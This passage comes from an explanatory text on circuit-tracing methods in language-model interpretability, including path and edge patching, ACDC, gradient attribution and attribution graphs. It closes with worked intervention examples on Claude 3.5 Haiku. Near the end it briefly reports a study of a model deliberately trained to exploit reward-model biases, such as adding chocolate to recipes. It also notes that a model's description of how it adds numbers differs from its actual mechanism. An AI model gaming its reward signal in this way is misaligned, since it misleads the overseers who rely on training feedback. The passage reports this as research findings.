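The effects of single paths still need not add up to the total effect. Let f₁(x) = x and f₂(z) = ReLU(z − 3), with a clean input of 2 and a corrupted input of 0. The clean output is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 and the corrupted output is 0, so the total effect is 5. Corrupting x_a, x_b, x_c and x_d one at a time lowers the output by 2, 2, 1 and 1, which adds up to 6. The sum is too large because f₂ outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are clean, so corrupting either path into it removes the same 1, and the sum counts it twice.

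Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues nominate a few paths as important, give all the others the corrupted input, and measure how far the output moves. They tried this on induction in a two-layer attention-only model. In the standard account, an induction head's keys read the copy of the previous token described earlier, while its queries and values depend only on the token at their own position. This account identified the main routes but explained only 28.2% of the two induction heads' effect on the loss, where 0% means doing no better than ignoring both heads. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised the figure to 48.6%, and adding paths from a few more recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. One of the two heads also tended to repeat earlier words whether or not the preceding words matched, and including paths for this behaviour brought the total to 73.5%.

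A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient on the tested prompts, but the model may also use other paths. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. Any set of paths that contains a majority gets a perfect score, and the remaining components look unimportant.

The test also can't detect the effect of anything the two prompts share. On prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", GPT-2 small continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Feeding noise into head 5.6 lowered this to 82.5%, but patching in the head's activity from a prompt with a different number left it at 88.0%. The team suspects that the head helps to recognise that the token is a number, a role that patching can't reveal because both prompts contain one. Patching is therefore useful for studying only how the size of the number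 matters, but it can mislead a researcher who wants to find every head involved.

### Patching edges and removing them automatically

An edge is a single connection from one component to another. Edge patching replaces only what passes along it, which is easy in a transformer because a component's input is a sum: the experimenter subtracts the sender's clean output and adds its corrupted one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, defines an edge's effect as

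s(i → j) = Y(clean run) − Y(clean run with edge i → j corrupted)

where Y is again the output score. If heads and MLPs are both nodes, an edge between them runs through skip connections only, unlike the direct paths of Wang and colleagues.

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 such edges, too many to examine by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the work with an algorithm called ACDC:

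1. Start with the full graph and choose a threshold τ.
2. Visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge into the current node, put the corrupted value on that edge and on all edges already removed. Measure how far the output probabilities now are from the full model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
4. If the divergence rises by less than τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise keep it.

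The edges that remain are the circuit. On the number task from the previous section, where GPT-2 small completes the end year of a war, ACDC kept 68 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and ACDC's circuit included all five types of component in theirs.

Each decision depends on the edges ACDC has already removed, so the order of testing can change which edges it keeps. Take the output min(1, M + B) from the previous section, where either route alone is enough. Removing M doesn't change the output while B is intact, so ACDC removes it. Removing B would then destroy the output, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC had tested B first, it would have removed B and kept M. Conmy and colleagues report one case, the induction task, where the order in which ACDC visited a node's inputs affected the results.

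The choice of score matters much more. Conmy and colleagues measured how well ACDC separates the edges of published circuits from all others, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC reached 0.869 on IOI and 0.853 on the number task with KL divergence, but only 0.589 and 0.461 with each task's own score, such as the logit difference. One reason is that removing a Negative Name Mover Head improves the logit difference, so a search that favours a high logit difference will always discard that head. Even with KL divergence, which penalises any departure from the model's output, ACDC recovered these heads only at very small thresholds.

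Published circuits are imperfect benchmarks, as Conmy and colleagues acknowledge, because people found them by hand and may have included wrong edges or missed real ones. On two small Tracr models, whose mechanisms are known, ACDC performed poorly when it patched in corrupted activations but recovered the circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros.

Testing edges one at a time is also slow. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a later method, which estimates all the edge scores from gradients, recovers known circuits better than ACDC does.

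### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when an experimenter ablates everything outside it. ACDC checks a version of this at every step, while Wang and colleagues measured it once, on their finished circuit. They used the three-name averages described earlier to disable every head outside the circuit, then compared the average logit difference with the full model's. The circuit's average differed from the model's 3.56 by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

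Averages can hide errors. If a circuit's logit difference is 2 too high on half of the prompts and 2 too low on the other half, its average matches the full model's exactly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the IOI score has this weakness, and they recommend measures such as average KL divergence, in which errors on different prompts can't cancel.

Even an exact match wouldn't prove that the circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit without the Backup or Negative Name Mover Heads. Its gap from the whole model was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, even though the model uses the missing heads. They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and checks that the two still behave alike. The simpler circuit failed when they removed whole classes of heads. The full circuit passed that test,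 but a search for the sets of heads whose removal made the two differ most found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. So the 26 heads can do most of the task alone, but this doesn't establish that the full model relies on them in the same way.

### One edge carries many paths

Patching an edge changes every path that uses it. Consider a small linear network in which the input reaches B both directly and through A, B feeds C, and C reaches the output both directly and through D. A and C copy what they receive, B adds its two inputs, D multiplies by 3, and the output adds C and D. With a clean input of 1, the output is 8:

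| Path | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Input → B → C → output | 1 |
| Input → A → B → C → output | 1 |
| Input → B → C → D → output | 3 |
| Input → A → B → C → D → output | 3 |

All four paths use the edge from B to C. If the corrupted input is 0, patching this edge removes all 8, so we can't tell from the result how much came through A or how much left through D. A circuit made up of important edges may therefore contain paths that nobody tested end to end.

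Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE* (short for Isolating Path Effects), test one complete path at a time. They calculate how the first node's output changes, pass that change to the next node, calculate how that node's output changes in response, and continue to the logits. For a path through nodes a, b and c:

Δ_a = f_a(x′_a) − f_a(x_a)

Δ_b = f_b(x_b + Δ_a) − f_b(x_b)

Δ_c = f_c(x_c + Δ_b) − f_c(x_c)

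Here f is the function that a node computes, x is its normal input, and x′ is its input on the corrupted prompt. Removing the path instead of corrupting it changes the first line to −f_a(x_a). Each node receives its normal input plus the change from the node before it, and passes its own change only to the next node on the path. In the small network, corrupting Input → A → B → C → output lowers the output by 1, because D still receives the original value of C.

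All other paths keep their clean values, so the intervention measures one path's effect while everything else works normally. Two redundant paths can therefore both score zero, just as two redundant components can.

There are too many paths to test them all, so Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the logits. They extend a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold, assuming that no complete path has a larger effect than the partial path it contains. That assumption fails when paths cancel. If A sent −1 in the small network, B and C would both be zero, so the search would stop at C and miss two paths that contribute 1 and −1.

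On IOI, the method found 97.5% of the nodes in the hand-built circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. Brunello and colleagues also entered it in a public benchmark that measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the model's, where 0 is best. On GPT-2 small, it scored 0.02 with corrupted inputs, level with ordinary edge patching, and 0.28 when they removed paths instead. On Qwen-2.5, which has more layers, the corrupted-input version scored 0.57, against 0.72 for a random circuit and 0.01 for the best gradient method. They suspect the search found too few edges for a model of that size.

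The benchmark accepts only edge scores, so Brunello and colleagues scored each edge by summing the scores of its paths. The good result on GPT-2 shows that path scores can identify useful edges, but not that the individual paths are right, because the sum doesn't preserve each path's score.

### Skill paths

*Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also looks for whole paths, but its main concern is that a circuit for one skill can include routes for others. For example, prompts that test induction may also involve some arithmetic, and the resulting circuit will then include routes for arithmetic.

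They begin by splitting each layer of GPT-2 small into 29 components. An MLP normally receives the attention output and the residual stream together, so they rewrite it as

MLP(attn(X) + X) = MLP(attn(X)) + MLP(X) + Cps(X)

where Cps, the compensation component, is whatever must be added to make the two sides equal. The split is exact for any function because the remainder is defined that way. But it can leave the important part in the remainder. For the earlier layer f₂(z) = ReLU(z − 3) with two inputs of 2, both separate terms are 0 and the compensation is 1, the whole output. Chen and colleagues draw edges only between the other components, so their paths can't show a computation that requires both inputs at once.

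They then run ACDC on three versions of each text. For induction, the original might be "Generate a question with a", which the model continues with "question". The background version removes the skill but keeps other features of the text, and the self version keeps only the last token. A path counts towards the skill if it appears in the circuit for the original text but in neither of the other two. The path's score is the share of texts that meet this condition, so the score measures how consistently ACDC finds the path, not how much the path changes the output.

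Chen and colleagues checked the paths by removing them and counting how often the model still gave its original answer. They tested six sets of texts: one for copying information from the previous token, one for induction, and four for in-context learning, where the model follows a pattern set by examples in the prompt. Removing 500 random paths left 18% to 30% of answers unchanged, while removing the 325 to 622 paths found for a skill left at most 8% unchanged. These paths matter more than random ones, but the test doesn't show that they are specific to one skill, because removing the paths for any one set of texts also changed nearly all the answers on the other five. Some of this would follow if complex skills build on simpler ones, as Chen and colleagues argue, but paths that the model needs for almost any text would give the same result.

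As evidence that skills build on one another, Chen and colleagues report that 74% of the edges on the induction paths also lie on the previous-token paths, compared with 19% for the circuits that ACDC finds without the extra filtering. Skill paths can't pass a faithfulness test because, by design, they exclude the background and last-token effects that the full output also depends on. The search also takes a lot of compute, since the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of components. For 12 layers of 29 components each, one round takes roughly 121,000 runs. Chen and colleagues applied the method only to GPT-2 small.

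### Constrained patching for features

Isolating one route is also difficult for features in a cross-layer transcoder, because each feature writes to the outputs of many layers. Patching a single layer changes only part of the feature's output. Patching every layer while the model recomputes its MLPs may count the effect twice, because the feature's outputs to later layers already account for part of those MLPs' response.

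Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and change the feature's contribution to every MLP output in that range. They otherwise hold those outputs at their values from the normal run, so no other feature in the range can respond. The model then runs forward from the last layer of the range, and later MLPs respond as usual. Attention patterns stay fixed throughout.

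The end of the range therefore determines which indirect routes can still carry the effect of the intervention. In the earlier three-feature example, A contributed 1 to C directly and 3 through B. Setting A to zero removes all 4 if the range ends before B's layer, but only the direct 1 if the range includes that layer.

The same logic gives a prediction on a real prompt. An 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the attribution graph, "Analytics" features act on the answer mostly through features that promote an A in the right position, then "DA", then "DAG", all of them in layer 13 or later. Ameisen and colleagues suppress an "Analytics" feature over a range of layers that starts at layer 1, and they gradually extend the range to later layers. The effect on "DAG" should level off before layer 13, because by then the range includes most of what the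 feature sends to the intermediate features. Extending the range further holds more of those features at their normal values, so the effect should shrink. If the effect stayed as large when the range covered them all, the direct route would carry most of it and the graph would be wrong.

A researcher who reports one number from constrained patching has to say which range they used. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed whole groups of features on this prompt, they chose for each group the range with the largest effect on the answer. This is a reasonable way to test whether a group matters at all, but it makes effect sizes hard to compare between groups.

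The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph for this prompt, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where heads attend. Constrained patching can't test this over any range of layers, because it holds the attention patterns fixed.

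## How are routes traced without intervening on each one?

Every intervention needs at least one new run of the model, and even GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges to test. Attribution methods instead score thousands of routes at once, using activations from one or two runs and usually gradients. Each method either approximates the model or holds part of it fixed, and this choice limits which routes it can find.

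### Reading off the direct route

The simplest method is direct logit attribution. The model gets a token's logit from the inner product of the final residual stream with the token's unembedding vector. The stream is a sum of component outputs, so the logit is also a sum, with one term for each component. Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, write the term for component k as

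I(c_k) = c_k · d_t

where c_k is what the component added to the stream at the last position, and d_t is the direction that favours token t. To get d_t, they take the token's unembedding vector, subtract the average over the vocabulary, and apply the scaling from the final layer normalisation. They subtract the average because raising every logit by the same amount wouldn't change the probabilities. For IOI, one can use the difference between the vectors for "Mary" and "John" instead, which splits up the logit difference.

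Direct logit attribution takes one ordinary run of the model, but it covers only the route from a component to the output through skip connections. Wang and colleagues define the direct route more broadly, so that it can also pass through MLPs. In the IOI circuit, direct logit attribution should therefore give the Name Mover Heads high scores and the Previous Token Heads scores close to zero.

### Attribution patching

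Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, found a cheap way to include the indirect routes, which is to estimate the result of denoising instead of measuring it. If the output score Y changes roughly in a straight line as M's activation moves from its corrupted value to its clean one, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) ≈ (M(a) − M(a′)) · ∂Y/∂M

The gradient ∂Y/∂M, computed on the corrupted run, gives the change in the score per unit of change in M. All later layers can change as M changes, so the gradient includes routes through other components and through attention patterns.

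One backward pass gives this gradient for every activation in the model, so two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate every possible patch. Patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads separately at each position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much computation as four forward passes, and Nanda estimates that it is 30,000 times faster.

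He recommends the method for finding candidates to check with real interventions. For that purpose, missing an important component is worse than flagging an unimportant one, because activation patching can later rule out a false positive. In his tests, the estimate was decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for the whole residual stream.

Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to edges. Corrupting the edge from i to j changes j's input by a known amount, so the edge's effect is approximately

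s(i → j) ≈ (u_i − u_i′) · ∂Y/∂x_j

where u_i and u_i′ are the clean and corrupted outputs of i, and x_j is the input of j on the clean run. Three passes now score all 32,000 edges. The gradient still includes everything after j, so the score covers one edge followed by every route from j to the output.

### Why one gradient can mislead

A gradient describes what happens near one activation, but a patch can move the activation a long way. Take the three-feature example again, where A = 2 contributes 1 to C directly and 3 through B = ReLU(A − 1), and let C be the output score. Here are the estimates of what A contributes, compared with the result of actually setting A to 0:

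| Method | Direct | Through B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting A to 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient at A = 2 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Gradient at A = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average gradient from 0 to 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

When A = 0, feature B is inactive and a small increase in A won't activate it, so the gradient includes no effect through B. When A = 2, B is active, and extrapolating from the gradient treats B as if it could fall below zero. The direct route is linear, so all the error is in the indirect route.

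The failure at A = 0 is an example of saturation, where a unit's output is flat around its current input, so the gradient is zero even though a larger change to the input would change the output. Softmax can saturate too. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to its query has almost no effect on the attention pattern, but a full patch might shift its attention to another token.

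Integrated gradients, the method in the last row, averages the gradient over points on the line between the two activations. In the example, the gradient of C with respect to A is 3.5 when A is above 1 and 0.5 when A is below 1. The average is 2, and multiplying it by the change of 2 in A gives the correct total of 4. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov applied this averaging to edges in 2024 and called the method EAP-IG.

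Averaging accounts for curvature along the line, but not for redundancy. If the output is min(1, M + B) and B stays at 1, the gradient with respect to M is zero from M = 1 to M = 0. Integrated gradients therefore miss both routes, just as noising them one at a time does.

These methods date from 2022 to 2024 and still identify edges between whole components well. On the benchmark that Brunello and colleagues used, the best gradient method scored almost perfectly on Qwen-2.5. For features, researchers have recently turned to attribution graphs. Hanna and Ameisen used them in 2026 on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

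### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, brought attribution patching to features. They rewrite each activation x as a sum of sparse autoencoder features plus an error:

x = Σ f_i v_i + b + ε

where f_i is the activation of feature i, v_i its direction, b a fixed bias and ε whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The feature activations and the errors become the nodes of the graph. Attribution patching estimated most node effects accurately, but it came out too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream. This may be because these nodes have the most non-linear layers ahead of them. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients with ten points.

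To weight an edge from an upstream node u to a downstream node d, they define an intervention in two steps. The first gives u its patched value u′, holds every node between u and d at its clean value, and records the new value of d. The second puts this value of d into the clean run and measures the output score. They estimate the result from gradients:

weight(u → d) ≈ ∂Y/∂d × [∂d/∂u]_stop × (u′ − u)

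The label "stop" means the backward pass treats the intermediate nodes as constants, which removes the part of u's effect that passes through them. In the three-feature example, the derivative of C with respect to A is 3.5 if B can change and 0.5 with a stop on B. Multiplying 0.5 by A's change of −2 gives −1, the loss of A's direct contribution.

The first factor, ∂Y/∂d, has no stop, so the weight combines a direct step from u to d with all the routes from d to the output. A large weight can therefore come from a weak connection into a very influential node.

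Marks and colleagues also place nodes on the residual stream after every layer. The features and the error at a layer add up to the whole stream, so holding them constant also blocks the skip connection. This prevents edges from skipping a layer, so these circuits can contain the same repetitive chains as the residual-stream graph of GPT-2 small described earlier.

One case study is subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, as in "The girl that the teacher sees has". Both models in the study, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, appear to use two parallel pathways. In one, features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verb forms everywhere. In the other, features that mark where the clause begins and ends help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the verb.

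In feature circuits, about 100 nodes explained most of Pythia's performance on agreement tasks, while neuron circuits needed around 1,500 to explain half. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of features, since a single error node can carry a great deal of information. The evaluation also skipped the first third of each circuit, because early nodes respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones. To get circuits small enough to label by hand, Marks and colleagues cut them down to 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma. The two-pathway account comes from these smaller circuits, which had a faithfulness of only 0.21, meaning they reproduce about a fifth of the behaviour.

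### Building an attribution graph

The gradient is only an estimate in attribution patching because the network between two nodes is curved. Ameisen and colleagues get round this by making that part of the network linear before they take any gradients. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set out the procedure, which for one prompt goes as follows:

1. Run the model and record its activations, attention patterns and normalisation denominators (the numbers by which layer normalisation divides the stream).
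2. Replace each MLP with its transcoder features, and add an error node equal to the true MLP output minus the transcoder's. Every activation and logit now matches the original model's on this prompt.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and the denominators at their recorded values. The only non-linear steps left are the features' own activation functions.
4. Choose the output tokens to explain. Hanna and Ameisen take the most probable ones until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.
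5. For each target, which is a feature or an output token, take the vector with which it reads the stream. This is the encoder vector for a feature and the centred unembedding vector for a token. Propagate it backwards through the frozen network, letting no gradient pass through other features.
6. At each earlier node, take the inner product of the resulting gradient with what that node wrote. This number is the weight of the edge.

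For a source feature s and a target t, the edge weight is

A(s → t) = a_s × Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ · (J_ℓ e_t)

Here a_s is the activation of s on this prompt, d_s,ℓ is the decoder vector that s writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the vector t reads with. The sum has one term for each layer that s writes to before t reads, so a transcoder that writes to only one layer has a single term. The matrix J_ℓ carries e_t back from the target's layer and position to layer ℓ at the source's position.

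J_ℓ is a sum over all the linear paths from the source to the target. Each step of a path either follows the skip connection, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's OV matrix and the recorded attention weight. If only one attention head lies between the source and the target, and both are at the same position, then J = I + α·OV, where I is the identity matrix (the skip connection) and α is the attention weight from the target position to the source position. If they are at different positions, J = α·OV, because the skip connection doesn't carry information between positions.

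The edges into a feature add up to its total input, apart from any fixed bias. Edges from token embeddings and error nodes have the same form but omit a_s. The edge values are exact for the frozen network. For the original model, they hold at the recorded activations and can become inaccurate as an intervention moves the model away from those activations.

An edge weight in an attribution graph also means something different from one in a sparse feature circuit. In the three-feature example, the edge from A to B has a weight of 2 in an attribution graph, because A adds 2 to B's input. The method of Marks and colleagues would give it a weight of magnitude 6 if it used a single gradient, because it also multiplies by B's effect of 3 on the output.

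Each target needs its own backward pass, so the compute required grows with the number of active features. Hanna and Ameisen attribute from at most the 7,500 most influential features. With one transcoder per layer, computing a graph took seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model.

### Adding up all the routes

An edge gives only the direct effect of one node on another. To include indirect routes, Ameisen and colleagues compute an influence score from the whole graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix **A**, with a row for each target and a column for each source. (Bold letters are matrices here, unrelated to features A and B.) The influence matrix is

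**B** = **A** + **A**² + **A**³ + … = (**I** − **A**)⁻¹ − **I**

**A** contains the one-step paths, **A**² the two-step paths, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of its scaled edges, and each entry of **B** is the total strength of all paths from one node to another. The sum ends because the graph has no loops.

In the three-feature example, C receives 1 from A and 3 from B, so these edges scale to 0.25 and 0.75. B's only incoming edge is from A, so it scales to 1. The direct path from A to C has a strength of 0.25, and the path through B has a strength of 1 × 0.75 = 0.75. A's total influence on C is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.

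If the direct contribution is −1 instead of 1, C receives −1 + 3 = 2. A's net effect has halved, but the absolute values are the same, so A's influence is still 1. If the direct contribution were −3, the two routes would cancel, and A's influence would still be 1. Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative edges to zero before scaling. With a direct contribution of −1, all of C's scaled input would then come through B, and A's influence would again be 1.

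This happens because influence measures shares of input, which sum to 1 at every node. A node that is the only source of everything in the graph therefore gets an influence of 1, whatever the sizes and signs of its effects. If the transcoder had failed to learn B and an error node had taken its place, A's influence would drop to 0.25. Influence can rank nodes within a graph, but telling whether two routes work together or against each other requires the signed edges.

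The same procedure gives the replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that begins at the prompt's token embeddings. The rest begins at error nodes. On one example prompt, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

Hanna and Ameisen used influence to study whether Qwen-3 models plan ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to output "an" before it can output "accountant". In the graphs, features for "accountant" are already active at "is". The team measured what proportion of the total influence from the prompt to the output passes through such planning features. For words that need "an", the proportion tended to be larger when the model output the right article. For words that need "a", it tended to be larger when the model output the wrong one, though the difference was smaller.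 The planning features also had much weaker effects when the team froze all other features, so their direct route to the output can't alone explain which article the model outputs.

### Pruning

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it in two stages. They first score each node by its influence on the output tokens, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, and keep the top nodes that account for 80% of the total. They then recompute influence on the smaller graph, score each edge by its scaled weight times its target node's score, and keep the top edges that account for 98% of the total.

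Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, lowering the node threshold from 95% to 80% reduced the graph from 236 nodes to 55 and the completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. That score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, not counting error nodes.

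Absolute values are useful at this stage because a feature whose two routes cancel keeps a high influence. It stays in the pruned graph, where a researcher can see from the signed edges that the routes oppose each other. If negative edges counted as zero, pruning would remove them. Under either rule, a route spread over hundreds of weak features is likely to disappear, because no single feature on it scores highly enough to be kept.

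### Tracing credit in a single forward pass

In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen and colleagues propose UNPACK, a method that needs no gradients, interventions or transcoders. It starts from the observation that attention heads and MLPs share the form φ(S)U. The scores S determine how strongly each item is selected, φ turns the scores into weights, and U holds the items' values.

For a head, the items are token positions, S contains the match scores between the query and keys, and φ is softmax. For an MLP, the items are neurons, S contains their inputs, and φ is the activation function. The inputs behind these scores are sums of the outputs of earlier components, so one can calculate how much each earlier component contributed to selecting an item.

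UNPACK begins with the direct logit attribution of each component and passes this credit backwards. It first splits a component's credit among the positions or neurons it selected, according to how much each contributed. It then splits each share among the earlier components that drove the selection. It repeats both steps until all the credit reaches the token embeddings. The result is a list of signed paths, each labelled at every head to show whether it went through the queries, keys or values.

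The query and key labels cover what an attribution graph leaves out, including the change in attention that decides between Mary and John on IOI. On 100 IOI prompts with GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues compared versions that trace credit only through keys with versions that trace it through all three inputs. Among tokens other than the special one at the start of the text, "Mary" got the most credit on 38% to 58% of prompts with keys alone, and on 98% or 99% with all three inputs.

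That result could still come from simple copying, since credit for saying "Mary" naturally flows back to where "Mary" appears. So they also traced what favours "John" over "Mary" and compared the two mentions of "John". In the version they used for their main experiments, the first mention got 22.2% of the positive credit and the second got 7.3%. On control prompts with three different names, the third name got 23.9% of the credit for itself and 8.7% of the credit for an unrelated name. The second "John" therefore gets about as much credit as an unrelated name, which fits its role in the circuit as the signal to suppress "John". The gap between the two mentions also appeared in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

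They also started the trace from heads inside the circuit and checked three connections that Wang and colleagues had described:

| Receiving heads | Input | Expected senders | Traces that found a sender | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name Mover | Queries | S-Inhibition | 100% | 1 |
| S-Inhibition | Values | Duplicate Token | 95% | 1 |
| S-Inhibition | Values | Induction | 96% | 2 |
| Induction | Keys | Previous Token | 98% | 3 |

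The rank is the position of the first expected head among all earlier heads, excluding layer 0 and the MLPs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without this exclusion, MLPs and early heads get large scores just because so many paths run through them. The results are good for a method that runs the model once, but the researchers knew which input to look at in each case.

The credit also depends on rules that don't come from the model. For example, Chen and colleagues give a head's queries, keys and values one third each. Proportional splitting has a similar problem when two inputs are both necessary. In the earlier example of ReLU(z − 3) with two inputs of 2, it gives each input half the credit, although removing either one would reduce the output to zero. Chen and colleagues say their scores describe what the model computed on a given input, not what it would compute if something changed.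 They have tested the method only on IOI.

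## Do traced routes predict what interventions do?

An attribution graph describes a substitute model that matches the original's output on one prompt but may compute it in different steps. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a source of predictions. They use constrained patching to suppress a group of features in the original model, then check whether later features and the answer change as the graph implies.

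Suppressing a group usually means setting its features to the negative of their normal activations, or to a larger negative multiple, because setting them to zero often changes the answer too little to be informative. These interventions can therefore show that a route matters, but the size of the change doesn't measure how much of the answer normally comes through it.

### Two routes to "basketball"

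The graph for the Michael Jordan prompt has two main routes. One runs from the words "plays" and "sport" to the names of sports in general. The other runs from the name through the basketball features, which also lower the logit for "football". If these routes run in parallel, suppressing the features at the start of one should damage the answer but leave the features at the start of the other mostly unchanged.

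As predicted, suppressing either the "sport" group or the "Michael Jordan" group had a large effect on the basketball logit and a comparatively small effect on the other group. Suppressing the basketball features that lie between the name and the answer also had a large effect on that logit, so the model uses the indirect route through them.

This is good evidence that neither group depends much on the other, but it doesn't show how the model combines them. Suppressing either group would lower the logit whether the model adds their contributions or requires both at once, as in the M × B example. The experiment also doesn't isolate the direct connections from the name to the answer, because suppressing the name features weakens the direct and indirect routes together.

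### Adding 36 and 59

In the addition case, Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku is given "calc: 36+59=" and answers 95. In the graph, one route works out the last digit while others work out the approximate size of the sum. On the last-digit route, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. On the least precise size route, features for approximate numbers lead to a feature for sums near 92. The routes meet at features for sums ending in 95.

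Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle of these routes lookup table features, and they give a short argument for why the route needs them. Let f(a, b) be the input to some feature when the two numbers are a and b. Each number contributes its own term to this input, so

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Suppose the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The left side is then positive, so at least one term on the right is positive too. This means the feature also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't stand for "the sum is 5". Features for the separate numbers therefore can't produce a general sum feature directly, and the route must go through something in between.

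According to the graph, damaging the last-digit route should leave the size of the answer roughly right. When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the whole last-digit route weakened, the size route stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still 9, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9.

The same reasoning predicts 92 when the "ends in 9" features are suppressed, since 6 + 6 = 12. The model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against taking this kind of numerology too seriously, and I think the results show less than the 98 alone suggests, because the graph predicted which part of the answer would be wrong but not which digit would replace it.

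Suppressing features for the approximate size of the two numbers weakened the size route but did not change the last digit. Suppressing the lookup features for 6 + 9 spread the model's answers over a range of about 5, and suppressing the features for sums ending in 95 spread them even more widely. These results fit two routes with separate functions, but they don't fit the model's own explanation. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school.

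A less obvious addition problem gives a sharper test. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found the same 6 + 9 lookup feature active when the model had to supply the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. Suppressing the lookup feature had a weak direct effect on the output, but its indirect effect, through the sum and output features, was strong enough to change the year. Replacing the feature with the lookup feature for 9 + 9 changed 1995 to 1998, as arithmetic predicts, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

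### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a link between the two cities. Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the graph. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for saying a capital to promote "Austin". "Dallas" features also have direct positive connections to "Austin" features.

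The interventions gave these results:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" features weaken, "say a capital" features barely change, and the model names other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" and "say Austin" features weaken, and "Texas" features barely change |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model gives a completion that isn't a capital |
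| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

For the last of these, the team took the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland. This swap is the most informative test because it changes the middle step but leaves "Dallas" in the prompt. The answer changed to California's capital, which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain. The later part of the route therefore finds the capital of whichever state it receives.

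The swap gives much less evidence about the direct route. Suppose the Texas features normally add 3 to the score for "Austin" and the direct connections from Dallas add 1. Setting the Texas features to zero would leave 1. Setting them to the negative of their usual values would leave −3 + 1 = −2, while the California features raise the score for "Sacramento". The model would output "Sacramento" whether the direct connections added 1 or nothing. The result shows only that the direct route was too weak to keep "Austin" the top answer under an intervention of that strength.

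Suppressing the "Dallas" features doesn't isolate their direct route to the "Austin" features either, because it also weakens the "Texas" features. A proper test would keep the Texas features at their normal values and remove only the Dallas features' direct input to the Austin features.

Another case in the same paper shows that a changed answer is weak evidence about the relative strength of two routes. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases of reward models, which score responses during training. One of these biases favoured chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best soup ingredient in one word, the model said "Chocolate". In the graph, features for reward-model biases weakly supported this answer, both directly and through features for baking ingredients. Routes that didn't involve the bias features supported it more strongly.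 Strongly suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". Removing a minor contribution would be enough to do that if "chocolate" was only slightly ahead.

### Two-hop questions without shortcuts

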